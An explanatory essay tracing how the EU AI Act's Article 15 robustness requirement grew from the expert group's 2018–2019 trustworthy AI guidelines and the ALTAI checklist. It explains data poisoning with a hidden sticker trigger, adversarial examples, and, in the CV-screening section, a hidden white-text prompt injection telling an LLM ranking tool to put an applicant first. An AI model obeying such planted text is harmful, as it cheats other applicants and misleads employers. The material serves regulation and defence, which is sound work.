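# Origins of the AI Act's robustness requirement in the trustworthy AI guidelines

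## What Article 15 requires and which documents led to it

Article 15 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure against attack. The Act applies directly in every member state. High-risk systems are those in categories that the Act subjects to binding requirements, such as systems that employers use to choose among job applicants or that work inside medical devices. Nathalie Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that most regulators elsewhere had gone no further than ethics guidelines and recommendations. The EU had started with guidelines too. In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which Smuha coordinated. The group published a draft that December,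 five and a half years before the Act, and robustness was already among its requirements.

### The five paragraphs

The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the article in full. Under the general duty in paragraph 1, developers must build a high-risk system so that it reaches "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and performs consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle, including the years after it is sold. The paragraph contains no figures and does not define the three terms. The appropriate level may well differ between a system that reads medical scans and one that sorts job applications.

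Paragraph 2 is an instruction to the Commission, so a company cannot breach it. The Commission must encourage "the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies" for accuracy and robustness. A benchmark is a fixed test that gives comparable scores for different systems. The Commission must do this together with interested parties and with bodies such as metrology authorities, the public institutes responsible for units and methods of measurement.

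Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The choice of metric matters. If 5 of every 100 photographs screened for skin cancer show a cancer, a program that labels every photograph harmless is right 95% of the time but finds no cancers. A buyer would want to know the share of cancers found as well as the share of correct answers. Paragraph 3 mentions only accuracy, but Article 13, which governs the instructions for use, also requires them to cover robustness and cybersecurity.

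Paragraph 4 of Article 15 sets out the robustness requirement. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its surroundings, particularly those arising from its interaction with people or other systems. The paragraph requires both technical and organisational measures. It gives technical redundancy as one way to achieve robustness, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". For example, a spare component could take over, or the system could stop safely. The word "may" leaves the choice of method open.

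The rest of paragraph 4 concerns systems that keep learning after they reach the market. Their developers must remove, or else reduce as far as they can, the risk of feedback loops, in which "possibly biased outputs" shape the data that the system takes in later. If the skin-cancer system retrained itself each month on its own past diagnoses, it would learn from last month's mistakes as if they were correct and could repeat them with more confidence.

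Paragraph 5 turns to deliberate attack. Systems must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" through weaknesses in the system. Here the drafters left out "as possible", though they softened the duty in another way, since the protective measures need only be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. A list of weaknesses peculiar to AI follows, and for each of them developers must, "where appropriate", take measures to prevent, detect and respond to the problem:

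- data poisoning, or tampering with the training data;
- model poisoning, the same thing done to a ready-made component that the developer builds on;
- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err (the article's other name for this is model evasion);
- confidentiality attacks, which extract private information from a model;
- model flaws.

The last item fits the list badly. A flaw is something an attacker uses, and it can also do harm with no attacker around.

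### Who must comply

*Article 16* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an annotated online copy of the Act, requires providers to ensure that their high-risk systems meet all the requirements of the section that contains Article 15. A provider is a person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A public agency that builds a system for its own use can be a provider, even if it charges nothing. If a hospital buys a diagnostic system from a manufacturer, the manufacturer is responsible for meeting Article 15, and the hospital is a deployer with different, lighter duties.

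An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is if its use is listed in Annex III to the Act, which includes uses in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The second is if it is a safety component of a product covered by the existing product laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and an outside body must assess that product before sale. Many medical devices fall into this second group.

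The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It left the wording of Article 15 unchanged but postponed its application to December 2027 for the Annex III uses and August 2028 for products. It also changed who must comply with the article directly. Machinery moved to a part of Annex I where the Act's own requirements mostly do not apply, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules. For the remaining Annex I products, the Commission may limit particular duties, including those in Article 15, where product law already protects people at least as well.

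A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes over the provider's duties. Since the amendment, the original provider must generally tell the new one about "known limitations and failure modes", which also bears on robustness.

### Robustness in one image classifier

In machine learning, robustness means maintaining performance when inputs or conditions change. The skin-cancer system can illustrate these changes. It is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, here "harmless" and "suspicious". Its developers collect many thousands of photographs labelled by doctors, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model, its parameters, until its answers match the labels as often as possible. The developers keep some photographs, say a thousand, out of training so they can test the model on them.

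Ordinary test photos come from the same clinics and cameras as the training photos but were not used to train the model. If the model gets 950 of the thousand right, its accuracy is 95%. That figure is a reliable forecast only for future photos that resemble the old ones.

Now a clinic buys a new camera that makes skin look a little redder. A dermatologist would hardly notice the change, but it might affect the model's predictions, because training reinforces any pattern that predicts the labels, and redness may have been one. The model's accuracy at this clinic could fall to 80% even though nobody did anything wrong. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) uses the example of a new X-ray machine. A change in the patients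 can lower accuracy in the same way, for instance when a model trained mostly on pale skin is used in a city where many people have dark skin.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give the wrong answer. Suppose an attacker has a copy of the model and a photograph of a cancer that the model correctly calls suspicious. For each pixel, they can calculate whether making it slightly brighter or slightly darker moves the model's answer towards "harmless", and then change it slightly in that direction. Each change is too small to see, but hundreds of thousands of them together can flip the answer while the picture looks the same to a person. An attacker could also want the opposite error. For example, a clinic that wants an insurer to pay for a removal would want the answer "suspicious". The 95% result on test photos gives almost no information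 about this risk, because those photos are a sample of what normally turns up, whereas the attacker searches for the one variation that fails.

Data poisoning happens before or during training. For example, an attacker who can add photographs to the training data could insert a few hundred images of cancers, each with a small blue sticker beside the cancer and a label saying it is harmless. The model learns to classify photographs with a blue sticker as harmless. It still scores about 95% on the test photographs, which have no stickers, so the developers don't notice a problem until someone submits a photograph with one. A cruder attacker could add wrong labels at random to make the model less accurate overall.

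Machine-learning researchers commonly use "robustness" to cover both distribution shift, such as a new camera, and adversarial examples, such as an altered photograph. Article 15 separates the two. Paragraph 5 treats adversarial examples and data poisoning as matters of cybersecurity, while paragraph 4 covers robustness in the article's own sense, which is resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The article does not use the term "distribution shift". The new camera fits most naturally under paragraph 4, which refers to inconsistencies in "the environment in which the system operates", but this is an interpretation that the drafters did not spell out.

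### How the text became law

An EU law of this kind begins with a proposal from the Commission. The Council, made up of national ministers, and the directly elected European Parliament each work out a position on it, usually with many amendments. Negotiators from the three institutions then agree on a single text, which the Parliament and the Council must both approve. For the Act, European Sources Online dates the informal deal to 9 December 2023, the Parliament's vote to 13 March 2024 and the Council's to 21 May.

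The text of a law can change a lot after the Commission proposes it. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records that a whole chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, was added after the proposal. A phrase in Article 15 may therefore come from the Commission, the Council, the Parliament or a compromise in the final talks, and the main way to find out is to compare the successive versions.

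Two sorts of supporting text matter for reading the article. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that stand before the articles of an EU law. They explain the articles and do not bind anyone by themselves. Article 15, for instance, mentions fail-safe plans without describing one. *Recital 75* on artificialintelligenceact.eu has the description: mechanisms that let a system "safely interrupt its operation" when it detects certain anomalies, or when it is working outside limits set in advance. A developer learns from this what the legislators had in mind, but the obligation itself comes from the article. (A Commission proposal also carries an explanatory memorandum, where the Commission gives its reasons. EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) reproduces the one for the Act.)

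Harmonised standards, which come at the end of the process, are technical documents that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. They can contain the test procedures and thresholds that Article 15 lacks. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the requirements it covers. Providers may choose another method, but then they have to show that it meets those requirements.

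### The documents in order

Eight documents lead from the expert group to the Act. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) described itself as "not legally binding" and not an official Commission document. The final guidelines followed the next spring, and the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page is their official record. In the White Paper, a policy paper, the Commission set out options for regulation and asked for comments. No document in the table before the last row is legally binding.

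| Date | Document | Issued by | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2018 | 2018 draft | Expert group | Draft ethics guidelines for public consultation |
| 8 April 2019 | 2019 guidelines | Expert group | Final guidelines, with seven requirements for trustworthy AI |
| February 2020 | White Paper | Commission | Policy options for regulating AI |
| July 2020 | ALTAI | Expert group | Revised self-assessment questions based on the guidelines |
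| 21 April 2021 | 2021 proposal, COM(2021) 206 | Commission | First draft of the Act |
| 6 December 2022 | Council position | Council | The governments' amended version ("general approach") |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament position | Parliament | The Parliament's amendments for the negotiations |
| 13 June 2024 | The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 | Parliament and Council | Adopted law, published on 12 July 2024 |

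*Recital 27* of the Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, cites the expert group's 2019 guidelines and restates their seven requirements. It describes the second, technical robustness and safety, as "robustness in the case of problems" and resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance. The first part corresponds closely to paragraph 4 of Article 15, and the second to paragraph 5.

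The similarity between the recital and Article 15 is weaker evidence than it seems that the article came from the guidelines. The recital says the guidelines should inform the design of AI systems, voluntary standards and codes of conduct, but it does not say that Article 15 came from them. The recital and the article also belong to the same 2024 law, so their similarity cannot show which wording came first. Establishing that requires going back to what the expert group wrote in 2018 and 2019.

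## How the expert group wrote "technical robustness and safety"

The expert group wrote about robustness in both its draft of December 2018 and its final guidelines of April 2019. The two versions differ a good deal, so anyone who traces Article 15 back to "the guidelines" has to say which text they mean. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) gives the fullest account of how the group worked. As the group's coordinator, Smuha saw the process from inside and had an interest in defending the result. She writes very little about robustness, so the draft and final guidelines are better evidence on that subject.

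### Fifty-two people, nine meetings

The Commission set up the group in June 2018 and asked it to write ethics guidelines for the people and organisations that develop, deploy or use AI systems. It also asked the group for policy and investment recommendations for the EU institutions and national governments, and advice on new laws belonged in those recommendations. In the guidelines, which covered robustness, the members were advising engineers and managers on voluntary good practice, so they had no reason to write as precisely as the drafters of a law would.

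The 52 members came from 28 countries. In slides for a talk at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019), a philosopher in the group, counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Google, IBM, Airbus and Bosch each had someone in the group, as did the European consumer organisation BEUC, the trade union confederation ETUC and France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a Finnish businessman, chaired the group, and Nozha Boujemaa of Inria, a French computer science institute, led the working group on the guidelines.

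The group first met on 28 June 2018 and held nine meetings before it adopted the guidelines. The fifth meeting ended on 14 December, and the draft came out four days later. The remaining four meetings took place between January and 19 March 2019. Smuha writes that nine months is not unusual for a Commission expert group, but that this group was very large and had two reports to produce. A Commission group on digital technology and labour markets also had nine months, but only nine members. People inside and outside the group criticised the timetable.

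The group's rules of procedure required it to seek consensus and allowed a vote only if that failed. A member who disagreed could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion. All 52 members signed, although the final document includes a warning that they do not necessarily agree with every statement in it. Their acceptance of the wording is therefore weak evidence of what the machine-learning researchers among them believed about robustness.

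Smuha does not say who drafted those paragraphs. She records that the members argued most about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could learn any intellectual task a human can, and that this argument lasted until the last hour of the last meeting. She mentions no comparable dispute over robustness, so it was probably one of the easier requirements to agree on.

### The draft of December 2018

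In its 2018 draft, the High-Level Expert Group on AI gave trustworthy AI two components. The first was an "ethical purpose", meaning respect for fundamental rights, existing law and core values. The second was that a system be "technically robust and reliable", because well-meant systems can still do harm when their makers lack the skill to build them properly. For example, a hospital may buy a skin-cancer classifier with good intentions and still harm patients if the model misses cancers on photographs from a new camera.

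The group set out ten requirements below the two components, from accountability to transparency. It listed them alphabetically to stress that all were equally important. Robustness was eighth and safety ninth, so they were next to each other only because of alphabetical order.

The robustness section opened with one general sentence requiring algorithms to be secure, reliable and "robust enough to deal with errors or inconsistencies" in every phase from design to use, and to cope with wrong outcomes. This definition is circular, but it names what a robust system withstands. Four short paragraphs followed, on reliability and reproducibility, accuracy, resilience to attack, and the fallback plan for when a system fails. Safety had a single paragraph, in which a safe system was described as one that does what it is supposed to do without harming its users, resources or the environment.

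Some of the draft's material on robustness appeared in other sections, so several things that look like additions in 2019 were already there. Under data governance, the group warned that malicious data can change how a system behaves, especially if the system keeps learning. In its list of technical methods, it asked for systems that take "adversarial data and attacks into account" and can shut down safely. It also suggested adversarial tests and "bounty hunting", which usually means paying outsiders to find flaws. It described how small changes to an input can fool a neural network.

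### From ten requirements to seven

The 2019 guidelines set out three components of trustworthy AI, which must be lawful, ethical and robust, and list seven requirements below them. The group merged robustness and safety into one requirement, "technical robustness and safety", put it second on the list and tied it to the ethical principle of preventing harm. Within the requirement, resilience to attack moved from third place to first, while reliability and reproducibility moved from first to last.

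| Part | 2018 draft | 2019 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| General aim | Algorithms deal with "errors or inconsistencies" in every phase and cope with wrong outcomes | A "preventative approach to risks"; systems behave as intended even when their surroundings change or other agents act against them |
| Attack | Adversaries can exploit weaknesses, with hacking as the example; poor governance can let people tamper with data or give outsiders access | Attacks may target the data ("data poisoning"), the model ("model leakage") or the underlying software and hardware; developers also consider dual use and abuse |
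| Fallback | The system switches from a statistical to a rule-based procedure, or asks a human operator | The same two examples, with a footnote on cases where no human can step in at once |
| Accuracy | An AI's "confidence and ability" to classify, predict, recommend or decide correctly | The ability to make correct judgements; where some errors are unavoidable, the system can indicate how likely they are |
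| Reliability and reproducibility | Independent evaluators can confirm and reproduce results, though this can be difficult | A reliable system works properly with a range of inputs and situations; a reproducible one behaves the same when an experiment is repeated under the same conditions |
| Safety | A separate requirement: no harm to users, resources or the environment | Joined to the fallback plan: no harm to living beings or the environment; safety measures depend on the risk, and the risk on the system's capabilities |

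The group kept the fallback plan almost word for word but changed the general aim. In 2018 it asked for systems that can deal with errors, which assumes that errors will happen. In 2019 it asked developers to prevent harm, and it added two situations in which a system should still work as intended. One is a change in the operating environment, such as the clinic's new camera. The other is the presence of agents, "human and artificial", that interact with the system in an adversarial way. Such an agent could be a person who alters photographs to fool the classifier, or a program that submits thousands of variations to find one that gets through.

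The paragraph on attacks became more specific. The group now mentioned data poisoning by name, though the draft had already included the idea under data governance. Model leakage seems to be newer. The group did not define it, but the term suggests that an attacker obtains the model itself or information stored in it. The closest thing in the draft was a remark about giving "unauthorised entities" access to algorithms.

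A "dual use" technology can serve both good and harmful ends. The group used the term in its ethics chapter in 2018 and later moved it under security. This widened the security heading, because developers now had to consider attacks carried out with their system as well as attacks on it.

In the new sentence on safety measures, the group made the size of the risk depend on a system's capabilities. Under the Act, risk depends mostly on how a system is used, so a simple program that ranks job applicants can face stricter duties than a much more capable one that recommends films.

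The draft wrongly treated a model's confidence as part of its accuracy. Suppose the skin-cancer classifier gives a photograph a 70% chance of showing a cancer. Doctors can rely on that figure if about 70 of every 100 photographs with that score do show one. But a classifier could be right 95% of the time and still report 99% confidence in every answer, including the wrong ones. In 2019 the group dropped "confidence" from the definition of accuracy and asked separately that a system be able to indicate how likely its errors are.

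The draft also claimed too much for reproducibility, which it said guaranteed consistent results "across different situations, computational frameworks and input data". A model that fails with the new camera is still reproducible if it misses the same cancers every time anyone runs it. The 2019 text uses "reliability" for working across a range of inputs and situations and "reproducibility" for getting the same behaviour when an experiment is repeated, which is much closer to how researchers use the words.

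Not all of the cuts clearly improved the text. In 2018 the group admitted that results can be difficult to reproduce because many AI systems are complex, opaque and sensitive to training conditions. For example, training usually starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same data can produce slightly different models. In the final 2019 version, the group calls reproducibility critical and recommends "replication files" that retrace each step of development, but it leaves out the admission. A manager who reads only that version would have little idea that the requirement is hard to meet.

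The group also cut the opening sentence, which contained "errors or inconsistencies". That was the closest wording in either version of the requirement to the "errors, faults or inconsistencies" of Article 15. Under the 2019 text, developers should still minimise errors, but the two words no longer appear as a pair. The phrase in Article 15 therefore did not come from the final requirement alone.

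### Six weeks of comments

The consultation opened on 18 December 2018. Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines* gave the closing date as 18 January, but the High-Level Expert Group on AI accepted comments until 1 February, so it seems to have extended the deadline by two weeks. Even so, three church bodies complained about the consultation's timing and length, according to the European Commission's *Comments from members of the Art.17 Dialogue on the Ethics Guidelines*, an internal overview of comments from churches and humanists. The consultation received more than 500 comments.

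The group left itself little time to use them. According to the schedule in Metzinger's slides, the members were to reach consensus in principle on the first two chapters, the second of which contained the requirements, at their meeting on 14 February. If the group kept to this schedule, it settled the main points on robustness within two weeks of the deadline and left only the details for later.

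When the final guidelines came out, the group published a summary of the feedback with its replies. Smuha gives the main points in her article. Commenters disagreed about artificial general intelligence, and about whether the draft was too pessimistic or too optimistic. More of them agreed that the chapters should fit together better and that the group should explain what to do when two requirements conflict. Many also objected that the draft mixed up law and ethics.

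The group went from two components to three because of that last complaint. A small legal task force went through the text, and the group split "ethical purpose" into a lawful component and an ethical one. Robustness was already separate, so it became one of three components as a result of an argument that wasn't about robustness.

Smuha gives no reason for merging robustness with safety, or for any of the cuts. The request for better-integrated chapters may have encouraged the merger. Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, calls the final framework "more streamlined" but doesn't explain why it changed. The overlap between the draft's two requirements may also have been reason enough to combine them, though this is a guess. A fallback plan limits the harm when a system fails, and the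 draft's safety paragraph was partly about errors in operation.

In its submission, *Comments on the "Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI"* (2019), the German information security research centre CISPA argued that the group had wrongly treated security as part of robustness, when robustness is part of IT security. It wanted security to be a requirement of its own or to replace robustness. It also listed what the draft lacked, including confidentiality, protection against insiders and protection against tampering with the learning process.

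The 2019 text matches some of CISPA's suggestions. The heading "Resilience to Attack" became "Resilience to attack and security", and the text names data poisoning, which is tampering with the learning process, and model leakage, which is a failure of confidentiality. But the group kept security inside robustness and did not mention insiders. For the assessment questions, CISPA had also suggested that developers first describe the attacker they want to stop and what that attacker can do. For example, an attacker who can only upload photographs to the skin-cancer classifier has to experiment, while one with a copy of the model does not. The requirement lists attacks but does not describe attackers in this way. The group received more than 500 comments, and others may well have asked for more on security too, so the match does not show that CISPA's submission caused the changes.

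The same caution applies to the sentence on scaling safety measures to risk. ETNO, an association of European telecom operators, had asked for "strong proportionality and risk-based principles". But the group had already written in its draft that systems with more autonomy need more testing and stricter governance, so it could have taken the idea from its own text.

### Two footnotes and a research centre in Cambridge

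The strongest case for outside influence on the robustness requirement involves the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge University institute that works on the security risks of new technologies. Its co-founder Jaan Tallinn was one of the expert group's 52 members, as the Centre noted when the guidelines came out, and two of its researchers sent the group advice.

In *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's Draft*, Avin and Belfield praised the draft for including both robustness and safety. They wrote that each has its own research field and that the two "work best as stand-alone requirements". They compared an AI system to a bridge, which nobody would call trustworthy unless it was both resilient to attack and safe for the people on it. The expert group merged the two requirements despite this advice.

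They seem to have had more success on security. Their response quoted section 2.7 of the EU's Coordinated Plan on AI, which covers protecting AI from attack and preventing its abuse. Most of their suggestions came from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report they had both helped to write, on how criminals, terrorists and hostile states might misuse AI over the following five years. The draft's robustness requirement had cited neither source, but the final guidelines cite both in footnotes to the paragraph on attack.

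Smaller details support the same conclusion. One heading in the response is "Learning from and with the Cybersecurity Community", and the footnote that cites the report calls for the AI and security communities to converge. The footnote also lists Avin first, although the report's lead author is Miles Brundage. The draft had suggested adversarial tests and bounty hunting, while the final version's section on testing recommends "red teams", groups that deliberately try to break a system, and asks for outsiders to report weaknesses responsibly. Avin and Belfield had proposed both red teaming and responsible disclosure procedures.

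No document states that the group took these passages from the response. The group could have found the two documents another way, since the report was well known by then, the Commission had published its own Coordinated Plan eleven days before the draft, and Tallinn or another member could have suggested either. But the Cambridge response is the most likely source, because two citations in one paragraph match, with Avin's name moved to the front. Its other proposals, such as mathematical proofs that a system works as intended and security features built into AI chips, do not appear in the requirement.

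### Metzinger's objections

Thomas Metzinger signed the guidelines and then attacked them in public. He had already told an audience at the European Parliament that industry dominated the text and that it no longer contained any "non-negotiable Red Lines", meaning uses of AI that the group would rule out. He complained that only four of the group's 52 members were philosophers. He also warned of "ethics-washing", which he defined as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He thought AI needed binding and enforceable rules with democratic legitimacy.

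He went further in an article written after the guidelines were published, extracts of which appear in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and said that in places they claimed knowledge that nobody has. He was not proud of the compromise, but he considered it the best text on the subject in the world.

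He argued that only people can be trustworthy, and that good, robust AI will only help an untrustworthy company or government behave unethically with more success. He is right that robustness does not protect against a bad purpose. A surveillance system that keeps working in poor light and withstands tampering is a better tool for whoever runs it. The group's framework partly allows for this, since a system must also be lawful and ethical to count as trustworthy. After commenters raised the same objection about trust, the group added a paragraph to the final version explaining that trustworthiness concerns the people and organisations around a system as well as the technology.

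The robustness text partly supports the charge of vagueness. It contains no thresholds or test procedures, and leaving out the admission about reproducibility is a fair example of claiming to know too much. But the final version has a more concrete paragraph on attacks and a clearer definition of reliability than the draft.

Smuha answers critics of the guidelines' voluntary status without naming Metzinger. She points out that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and that expert groups cannot make binding rules, so the complaint was at best addressed to the wrong people. EU law already applied to AI in many areas, and nobody had declared a pause on new legislation.

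On industry influence, she argues that the consensus rule stopped any one set of interests from imposing its views, and that the worst disagreements were often not between companies, academics and civil society. This answers only part of the objection, because a consensus rule also makes it easy for a determined minority to block proposals, and Metzinger complained largely about what had been dropped.

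Smuha points out that the guidelines were only half of the group's work. In policy recommendations published in June 2019, the same experts asked the EU to consider binding rules for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. Her examples, which do not include robustness, are traceability, auditability and oversight before a system goes into use.

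## The assessment list, from pilot questions to the 2020 version

The expert group also turned its requirements into questions that organisations could answer about their own AI systems. A first set appeared in the 2018 draft and a pilot list in the 2019 guidelines. The final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), came out in July 2020. Organisations that use the list assess themselves, so they choose and judge the evidence.

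### The questions in the 2018 draft

The High-Level Expert Group on AI called its 2018 list preliminary. It wrote 16 entries on robustness and six on safety, many of which needed more than a yes or no answer. One was "What are the forms of attack to which the AI system is vulnerable?", and developers then had to say which of those attacks they could guard against. They also had to choose a definition of accuracy and explain how they measured it.

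The questions on fallback plans went further than the requirement, which only gave two examples of such a plan. The group distinguished between a system that gives wrong results, one that is unavailable, and one that gives "societally unacceptable results", such as biased ones. It let developers choose the thresholds for starting a fallback plan, but asked whether they had set any and whether they had tested the plan.

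The draft's questions on robustness already began with attacks, although the requirement listed them third. In 2019 the group moved attacks to first place in the requirement, but it may have done so as much to match the order of the questions as because it had decided that attacks mattered more.

The group promised that the final guidelines would adapt the list to four uses of AI: medical diagnosis and treatment, autonomous driving, insurance premiums, and profiling and law enforcement. Recruitment was not among them. The group instead published one general list and asked organisations to try it out.

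### The pilot

The pilot list followed the four parts of the 2019 requirement: resilience to attack and security, fallback plan and general safety, accuracy, and reliability and reproducibility. Among other things, the group asked whether developers had considered dual use and insurance against damage caused by the system. In the 2018 draft, it had mentioned insurance under accountability rather than robustness, as a form of compensation.

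According to the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019 and involved more than 350 stakeholders. They could give feedback in three ways. Anyone who registered could fill in an online survey, and members of the European AI Alliance, the Commission's online discussion forum, could share good practices there. Organisations could also volunteer for in-depth interviews. DataEthics.eu's *New Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* adds that there were fifty interviews, all with selected companies, and that the survey consisted of two questionnaires, one for technical and one for non-technical participants. (A co-founder of DataEthics.eu, Gry Hasselbalch, was a member of the expert group.)

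The participants had volunteered, so they were probably more interested in AI ethics than most organisations. If even they found a question hard to use, others would likely struggle with it too, but their approval of a question would have been weaker evidence that others could use it.

The expert group summarised the results on *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the website for ALTAI. Participants said the list could be improved in its feasibility, content and structure, and in its relation to existing rules and best practices. In response, the group shortened the list, removed overlapping questions, separated legal obligations from recommendations and cut back on adjectives that people could interpret in different ways. The summary does not break the feedback down by requirement, so it does not show whether the robustness questions changed because of the pilot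 or because the group itself reconsidered them.

### What the group changed in ALTAI

The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* gives 17 July 2020 as the date of the final version. The group kept four headings under technical robustness and safety but moved the fallback plan from a heading it shared with general safety in the pilot list to "Reliability, Fall-back plans and Reproducibility". This makes the plan look more like a way to keep a system working than a way to prevent injuries. Article 15 similarly treats backup and fail-safe plans as a means to robustness, but the regrouping is weak evidence that one text influenced the other.

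In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) count 21 main questions under the four headings. The 2018 draft had 22 entries on robustness and safety, so this part stayed about the same length even though the group shortened the list overall. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023) point out in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* that robustness has more questions than any other requirement in ALTAI.

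The sample questions that Radclyffe and colleagues quote show how the style had changed. Most begin with "Did you", and a developer can answer them with one word. One is whether the developers had used a red team or a penetration test, which is a deliberate attempt to break into a system. In 2018 the group had only suggested adversarial tests as a method, in a different chapter. ALTAI also has a question about cybersecurity certification, where developers would find it harder to overstate their answer because an outside body issues the certificate.

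The group kept a question from the pilot list about whether developers had taken specific oversight and control measures for systems that continue to learn, and left it under the heading of human oversight. In its 2018 draft, the group had already asked about a "stop button" for self-learning systems. A person who can stop a system may still not notice that its mistakes are feeding back into its learning. Article 15 addresses this problem with its rule on feedback loops.

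Borg and colleagues tried ALTAI on SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes automatically when it detects a pedestrian. Its fallback plan for distribution shift is a separate check on camera images, which the developers call a safety cage. If an image looks too unlike the training data, the system ignores the model's output and prompts the driver to take over. The developers worried most about the system braking when no pedestrian was there, because sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision, whereas a driver can still brake if the system misses someone.

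They also planned several versions of SMIRK, from one without a network connection to one that would retrain itself in each car every night. The answers to ALTAI's questions differ between these versions, and the team recommended that the next edition of the list account for such differences and for particular industries. The list evidently still lacked the tailoring that the expert group had promised in 2018.

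They considered all the robustness questions relevant but "very broad", and wanted references to existing safety and security standards. They also suggested splitting the requirement into "Accuracy and Robustness" and "Safety and Security". Article 15 is divided somewhat similarly, with accuracy and robustness in the paragraph on benchmarks and cybersecurity in its own paragraph. But their paper is unlikely to have influenced the Commission's proposal, which came out only a month later.

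### Five truthful answers about a CV-screening tool

Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants and is built on another supplier's language model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how such tools work. The tool extracts information from each CV, which is difficult because CV layouts vary so much, and turns it into lists of numbers that it can compare with the job description. It then scores the applicants and produces a shortlist, and a recruiter makes the final decision. Suppose the company answers five questions honestly. The two on testing for attacks and on monitoring come from ALTAI, and the other three come from the 2018 draft.

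**Did you red-team or penetration-test the system?** The company can answer yes, because it hired a security firm that spent three days trying to get into the applicant database and failed. But nobody tried attacking the tool through a CV. An applicant could add an instruction to rank them first, in white text on a white background, which the tool would read but the recruiter would not see. The company could also truthfully answer yes if the testers had got into the database and it had fixed nothing. CISPA's advice to describe the attacker first would have helped, because a list of attackers would surely have included the applicants.

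**Is the data representative of the task?** The company answered yes after testing the tool on 2,000 CVs from its first customers, all of them banks. That was true at the time, but when a hospital later buys the tool, the company doesn't know how well it ranks nurses' CVs, which contain different qualifications and career paths. The company may be unable to answer the question at all for the data behind the language model. Punzi and colleagues find that firms building on someone else's model can struggle to get the technical information they need to show compliance, although they are legally responsible for the finished system.

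**Is there a well-defined process to monitor whether the system meets its goals?** Yes, there is a monthly report. Out of 1,000 applicants, the tool shortlisted 50, and recruiters found 45 of them suitable, a success rate of 90%. But the recruiters never looked at the 950 people whom the tool had rejected. If 60 of those were suitable too, the tool missed 60 of 105 suitable applicants, which is more than half. The report would look equally good every month. ("Well-defined" is also just the kind of adjective that the group meant to cut back on after the pilot.)

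**Have you tested the algorithms for reproducibility?** The company ran the same CVs through the tool twice in one afternoon and got the same scores, so it answers yes. But it tested only one version of the language model, and two months later its supplier replaces that version with a newer one. When a rejected applicant complains, the company can no longer reproduce her score.

**Have you defined and tested fallback plans?** Yes, recruiters read the CVs themselves when the tool is down, and they practised this during a planned outage. This plan covers only one of the failures the group distinguished in 2018. If the tool keeps running but ranks people badly, nothing triggers the plan unless someone has set a threshold and is measuring the right thing.

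These answers are all honest, and each is somewhat useful. A company that has to answer the questions may discover that nobody has thought about outages. But the expert group didn't set a minimum accuracy, say how many attacks a system must withstand, or prescribe any particular test, so a careless developer can give the same five answers as a thorough one.

Outside researchers have recommended ways to make the answers more informative. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, an article on AI in hospitals, counts 63 questions in ALTAI and argues that a yes or no is not enough for a proper assessment, and that designers should also justify why they chose one safeguard over another. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* has a table of evidence that could support the answers on robustness, including penetration-testing reports, stress tests, fail-safe rules written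 in advance and a record of each version of the data and model. The version record would have helped the company with the rejected applicant's complaint. A company can complete ALTAI without following any of these recommendations.

The online version of ALTAI produces a diagram with a score for each of the seven requirements. Radclyffe and colleagues note that users cannot see how much each question contributes to the score or what happens to answers they type in as text. A high score for robustness is therefore hard to interpret, even for the company that received it.

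### The questions beside Article 15

Several of the subjects in the three lists reappeared as legal duties in Article 15, while others did not.

| Subject of the question | Where it appears | Counterpart in Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All three lists | Yes: an appropriate level of accuracy, with accuracy and its metrics stated in the instructions |
| Monitoring whether the system meets its goals | All three lists | Partly: consistent performance throughout the lifecycle |
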